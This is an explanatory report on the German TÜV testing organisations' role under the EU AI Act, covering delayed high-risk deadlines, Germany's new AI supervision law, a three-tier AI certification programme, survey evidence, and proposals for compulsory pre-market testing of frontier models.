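- From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems, including recruitment software. This is 16 months later than planned.
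- From 2 August 2028, they will apply to AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices, a year later than planned.

The compromise left critics on both sides. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and thinks the EU only bought time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Germany's trade union confederation, the DGB, had attacked the Commission's proposals from the other side, warning in its *Stellungnahme zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission für einen Digital Omnibus* of serious intrusions into employees' personal rights. The TÜV-Verband's declared aim was to simplify the rules without any loss of protection. TÜV Rheinland registered the same aim in June. Its entry, *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), is worded so similarly that it names "the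 TÜV-Verband" as the campaigner.

The settlement on medical devices may not last. The EU is also reforming its medical device rules, and the TÜV-Verband's statement *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (30 September 2026) warned that this reform could bring about the sector exit that negotiators had rejected in May. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December, and the TÜV-Verband responded the same day that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. If the exemptions become law, a notified body would still have to examine the tumour software, but under medical device rules that focus less on training data.

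### Who supervises AI in Germany

EU regulations apply directly, but each member state has to name the authorities that enforce them. The association called for quick national implementation in November 2024. The EU's deadline passed in August 2025, but the German cabinet did not approve a bill, the KI-MIG, until February 2026. The Bundestag passed it in June. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, cleared it in July after an attempt to send it to mediation failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026).

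The law took effect on 29 July 2026. According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), it makes the Federal Network Agency, best known for regulating telecommunications and energy networks, the central market surveillance authority for AI. The agency is also Germany's contact point under the AI Act and receives complaints. Some sectors keep their own supervisors. The financial regulator BaFin, for instance, oversees AI connected with regulated financial business.

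Industry had wanted a central authority too. When the cabinet approved the bill, Bitkom's president argued in *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) that the law would determine whether the AI Act became a project of innovation or bureaucracy. By June, Bitkom was welcoming the clear responsibilities. The internet industry association eco (2026) was less satisfied, because the agency's coordination centre cannot give instructions to the other authorities. Two supervisors could therefore judge similar software differently, and a company would have nobody to resolve the disagreement.

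The TÜV-Verband shares that worry. *KI-MIG*, its reaction to the Bundesrat's decision, welcomed the agency's central role and the survival of established sectoral supervision, but warned against diverging standards and duplicate structures. It also asked for enough staff and technical equipment for the agency to work effectively from the start. These resources matter most for the software that the association failed to bring under third-party testing. If a provider of recruitment software misjudges its own product, the agency may be the first outside body to examine it.

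A Bundestag amendment requires the government to review the new supervisory structure within 18 months of the law taking effect, which means by the end of January 2028. By then, the high-risk rules for recruitment software will have applied for about eight weeks, and those for medical devices will not apply for another six months.

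## AI certificates and tests for frontier models

The TÜV companies started preparing to test AI before the AI Act was final. In October 2023, TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen founded the joint venture TÜV AI.Lab, according to *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a partner profile from the European project EUSAIR. TÜV Saarland and TÜV Austria were not among the founders, although both belong to the TÜV-Verband.

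TÜV AI.Lab's main task is to turn legal requirements into measurable criteria and test methods. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems, but a tester needs a number, a set of test data and a method. The lab also contributes to technical standards. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* lists the lab, PwC Germany and others as partners in MISSION KI, an initiative to develop a voluntary minimum standard for low-risk AI.

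Franziska Weindauer, who runs the lab, was once head of policy at Bitkom and also advised the Federal Chancellery on digital policy, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Franziska Weindauer*. Joachim Bühler, the association's managing director, also used to work for Bitkom.

The lab's AI Act Risk Navigator is a free online tool that sorts AI systems and models into the Act's risk classes and shows which requirements apply. TÜV SÜD (2025) offers it under its own name. The tool helps small companies work out whether the strict rules apply to them, and it also introduces them to a testing firm. It does not test the system, and the accuracy of its classification depends on how well the company describes its product.

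### Three certificates

On 7 September 2026 the association announced a joint certification programme for AI, which TÜV AI.Lab had developed. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* promised it for the end of 2026. The heads of the TÜV companies launched the programme at a conference in Berlin on 26 November, and by then the association was giving 2027 as the date for regular operation.

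The programme has no single pass for "safe AI". Companies choose among three certificates, which Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes one by one:

| Certificate | What the tester examines |
|---|---|
| AI Core Check | Basic quality and safety requirements, for systems outside the high-risk area |
| AI Risk Coverage | The risks of a particular use, and how the provider limits them, through documents and site visits |
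| AI Assurance | In addition, selected properties of the system itself, such as how it copes with unexpected input |

An assistant that tells families which benefits they can claim for a relative in need of care, for example, would normally fall outside the high-risk class, so its provider could choose the AI Core Check. For AI Risk Coverage, the tester would ask what happens if the assistant gives wrong advice. A family might miss a deadline, and the provider would have to show how it prevents that, perhaps by sending difficult cases to a human adviser. The tester could then visit the provider to see whether such an adviser exists. For AI Assurance, the tester would also put questions to the assistant, including badly spelled or contradictory ones, and check the answers.

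If an authority used similar software to decide who receives public benefits, the system would be high-risk, and its provider would have to meet the AI Act's requirements with or without a TÜV certificate. Providers may assess most such software themselves, because the association failed to make independent assessment compulsory. The programme offers that assessment voluntarily. It also starts before the high-risk rules for this software apply in December 2027, so providers can find gaps early.

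### The pilots

Three partners tried out the programme: the software company Phnx Alpha, CoPilot Pflege and the police of Baden-Württemberg. The police are the most interesting because law enforcement is one of the fields in Annex III, though whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its task. Software that helps officers assess the reliability of evidence is high-risk, for example, but software that tidies up the minutes of a meeting is not. Hesse names the police as a partner but doesn't describe the system they submitted or the result, so readers can't tell from that account how demanding the trial was.

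TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* calls the pilot phase a success, but this does not mean that all three systems passed. According to Hesse, the experience from the pilots has yet to be incorporated into the final criteria, so a company that signs up in 2027 may face somewhat different requirements from those the police faced.

### What a certificate does not show

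As Hesse points out, a certificate cannot guarantee that an AI system makes no errors. A successful test can, however, put an upper limit on how often they are likely to occur. Suppose a tester draws *n* questions at random from those that real users ask, and the care assistant answers all of them without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5 percent, which is roughly any rate above 3/*n*.

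If a model gives 300 faultless answers, its error rate is probably below 1 percent. It takes about 3,000 faultless answers to show that the rate is probably below 0.1 percent. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month could still give ten seriously wrong answers. Somebody also has to judge each of the 3,000 test answers, which makes strict tests expensive.

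Even this result holds only for questions like those in the sample. If the government changes the benefit rules, or families start to ask about something new, the old test is little guide to the new answers. An update to the underlying general-purpose model can also change the assistant, even if the assistant's provider has changed nothing. A buyer therefore needs to know which version the tester examined, for which use and for which properties.

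Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023) write in *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher\*innen?*, a paper on voluntary AI certificates, that certified products must meet checkable requirements or go through a structured process with effective quality assurance. A good process makes good products more likely, but a careful provider with complete files can still have an unreliable system. AI Risk Coverage mostly examines the provider's work, through documents and site visits, while AI Assurance comes closer to examining how the system itself behaves, though only for the selected properties.

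On the day the AI Act came into force, TÜV AUSTRIA's *August 1, 2024* (2024) warned against certificates based only on "paper audits". It called them unsuitable for high-risk AI and said testers should also assess a system's function and performance. TÜV AUSTRIA also reported that even audits of complex models in its own projects took an acceptable amount of time and money. This is encouraging, but the company sold those audits and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

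### Seals that already exist

Some TÜV companies were selling or preparing their own AI tests long before the joint programme. TÜV Saarland's seal "Geprüfte KI-Anwendung" ("tested AI application") draws on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) requires applicants to assess the system's impact, review that assessment at planned intervals and after substantial changes, keep full technical documentation, and monitor the system in operation. These requirements mostly concern the provider's process. In its advertising, TÜV Saarland (2025) presents its own name as a guarantee of independent testing.

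TÜV Austria takes a more statistical approach. It developed an audit catalogue for AI in safety-critical applications with Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg, and presented it in September 2025 (TÜV AUSTRIA, 2025). The catalogue covers secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection. Its functional tests use independent data samples, which can reveal when a system does well on examples its developers have used but fails on new ones.

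TÜV SÜD also has a mark for low-risk AI. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* lists energy-saving sliding doors and self-driving transport vehicles in warehouses as early uses. The AI Core Check is for much the same part of the market.

It is unclear whether the joint certificates will replace these seals or be issued alongside them. Common criteria would help buyers compare a certificate from TÜV NORD with one from TÜV Rheinland. But if the companies also keep their own seals, a buyer may see "TÜV" on two products and not notice that one tester checked the provider's files while the other ran thousands of test cases.

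### The surveys

The association cites a survey as evidence that people want independent tests. For the association's 2026 AI study, the polling institute forsa surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 people aged 16 and over. According to Hesse, 90 percent saw risks in AI that nobody can currently assess, and 73 percent considered voluntary certificates and quality seals from independent bodies important. Asked whom they would most trust to test AI for safety, 55 percent chose independent testing organisations and 6 percent the makers.

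The September announcement had given a lower figure of 79 percent for people who fear "incalculable" risks from AI, and credited it to a study by the association. The two figures probably come from different surveys. With samples of about 1,000, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three or four points. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions may also have differed. It is easier to agree that a technology has risks nobody can yet assess than to say one fears them. Hesse reports the answers without the exact questions, so the rise from 79 to 90 percent is weak evidence that Germans have become more worried.

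The large majorities show that few people in Germany want to leave the testing of AI to its makers. Small changes in wording would hardly reverse such a strong preference for independent testers over makers. But if each person could choose only one answer, 39 percent chose neither independent testers nor makers, and some of them may have preferred a public authority. "Independent testing organisation" also sounds flattering, and many Germans will have thought of the TÜV that inspects their car.

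The survey cannot show that certificates make AI safer, because respondents have no way of knowing that. It also does not show that people would pay more or wait longer for a certified product. The 73 percent were judging voluntary certificates, so their answers lend little support to the association's more ambitious demand for compulsory tests of frontier models.

### From products to models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023, the association asked without success for outside tests of the most critical general-purpose models. Its entry in the Lobbyregister des Bundestags (2026) shows that by February 2026 it was again lobbying for clear rules on such tests.

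The demand gained new relevance on 8 June 2026, when Germany's National Security Council decided to set up a state institute for AI safety. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes a scientific body that is to evaluate advanced models and advise the government but has no regulatory powers. The institute began with a small core staff from the Federal Network Agency and the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority, and has its first seat in Berlin.

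Most interest groups welcomed the plan but wanted different things from it. The TÜV-Verband called for a close connection between research and practice. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) argued that the government did not know in enough detail what frontier models can do, and cited the new cyber capabilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. In its response to the decision, Bitkom asked for a research mandate clearly separate from those of existing bodies.

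On 21 September the TÜV-Verband went much further and demanded compulsory tests of frontier models before they go on the market. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, referred to recent security incidents. Public authorities or publicly commissioned independent testing organisations could carry out the tests. The association also wanted more resources for the German institute and for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. It said international agreements should lead to binding safety requirements.

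If testing is done "on public commission", the state could choose the tester. This would avoid much of the conflict of interest in ordinary certification, although TÜV companies could still earn money from the work.

In early November the association and TÜV AI.Lab published a joint white paper. TÜV-Verband's *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten* summarises it as a call for independent tests, European testing expertise and an internationally binding safety framework. *Frontier-KI*, an article in the IT trade magazine *manage it*, reports that the paper proposes evaluations during development, before deployment and in operation. These would cover a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the conditions of use together. In industrial plants, transport and energy supply, independent testing organisations would contribute their knowledge of the sector.

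Suppose a developer trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. An evaluation during development could reveal this ability before the model has customers. Before deployment, evaluators could try to get past the safeguards meant to stop criminals from using it. If an electricity company then gave the model access to its control systems, a tester who knows power grids could check which switches the model can operate, what it does when a sensor fails and how quickly staff can shut it out. Monitoring during operation would pick up incidents and the effects of updates.

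The early stage is a sensible addition to the September demand, because a test before market launch comes too late if a model causes harm during training or internal use. But the early stage is also the hardest for the EU to enforce. The EU can refuse access to its market, but it has much less power over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou that has not yet offered anything for sale.

### Does product testing carry over?

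Product testing works best when everyone knows what the product is for. A lift carries people between floors, so a tester can load it beyond its rated limit and see whether the brake holds. A frontier model, however, may draft letters in one office and write code for a chemical plant in another. Weindauer and von Janowski (2024) of TÜV AI.Lab similarly told small companies in *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* that the AI Act regulates applications of AI, not the technology itself, and treats general-purpose AI as an addition to its risk classes.

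There is also no agreed pass mark. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them, so a high score indicates both benefits and risks. The acceptable limit depends on who has access to the model, how strong the safeguards are and how much risk a society accepts. As with discrimination, setting that limit is a political decision rather than a technical one.

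A clean result means less for a model than for a lift. A tester who sees the brake hold has seen the lift do what it must, but a model's failure to break into a test network shows only that it did not succeed with those instructions and tools. Someone else may find better ones a month later. The arithmetic for the care assistant does not help much either, because nobody can draw a random sample of all the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model.

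These difficulties count against a simple certificate, but they also affect developers' own tests. Pralle and colleagues, legal researchers who do not discuss the TÜV proposal, see important benefits in the state being able to evaluate frontier models. Without that ability, Germany would depend on what foreign partner institutes choose to share. They report that German proposals would extend the institute's work beyond cybersecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to loss of control over AI. A government can learn about dangers from such evaluations even if they do not end in a pass or a fail.

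Pralle and colleagues advise clearly separating an institute that runs such evaluations from regulatory authorities, and suggest that it share only general findings with them. An institute without legal powers needs developers to hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and developers may refuse if they fear that a regulator will use the findings against them. The researchers note that early access may be hard to get even with this separation, as reports about Britain's institute indicate.

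A legal duty to submit models would make voluntary access less important, but it could encourage developers to do only what the law demands, or to release their models later in Europe. If lawmakers want compulsory tests, it would make sense to have a separate body run them and keep the institute for research. Since the AI Office already supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, that body would probably have to be European.

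Lawmakers would also have to decide which models need the test. Pralle and colleagues argue that a security institute should look beyond the general-purpose models in the AI Act's highest risk group. A specialised model trained on genomes, for example, might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But they warn that too broad a definition could overstretch the institute. The problem would be more serious with a compulsory test, because every model covered would have to wait for a result.

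Staffing is one argument for private testers. Ordinary public-sector pay in Germany may be too low to attract specialists in frontier AI, and Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report of a 45 percent rise in pay for AI safety experts since 2023. TÜV companies can pay more flexibly than an authority. They also have engineers who know how power stations and chemical plants fail, which is valuable when a model is connected to such a facility. That experience is of little use for judging whether a model can help to design a pathogen, so for that work the TÜV companies would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the state institute and the developers.
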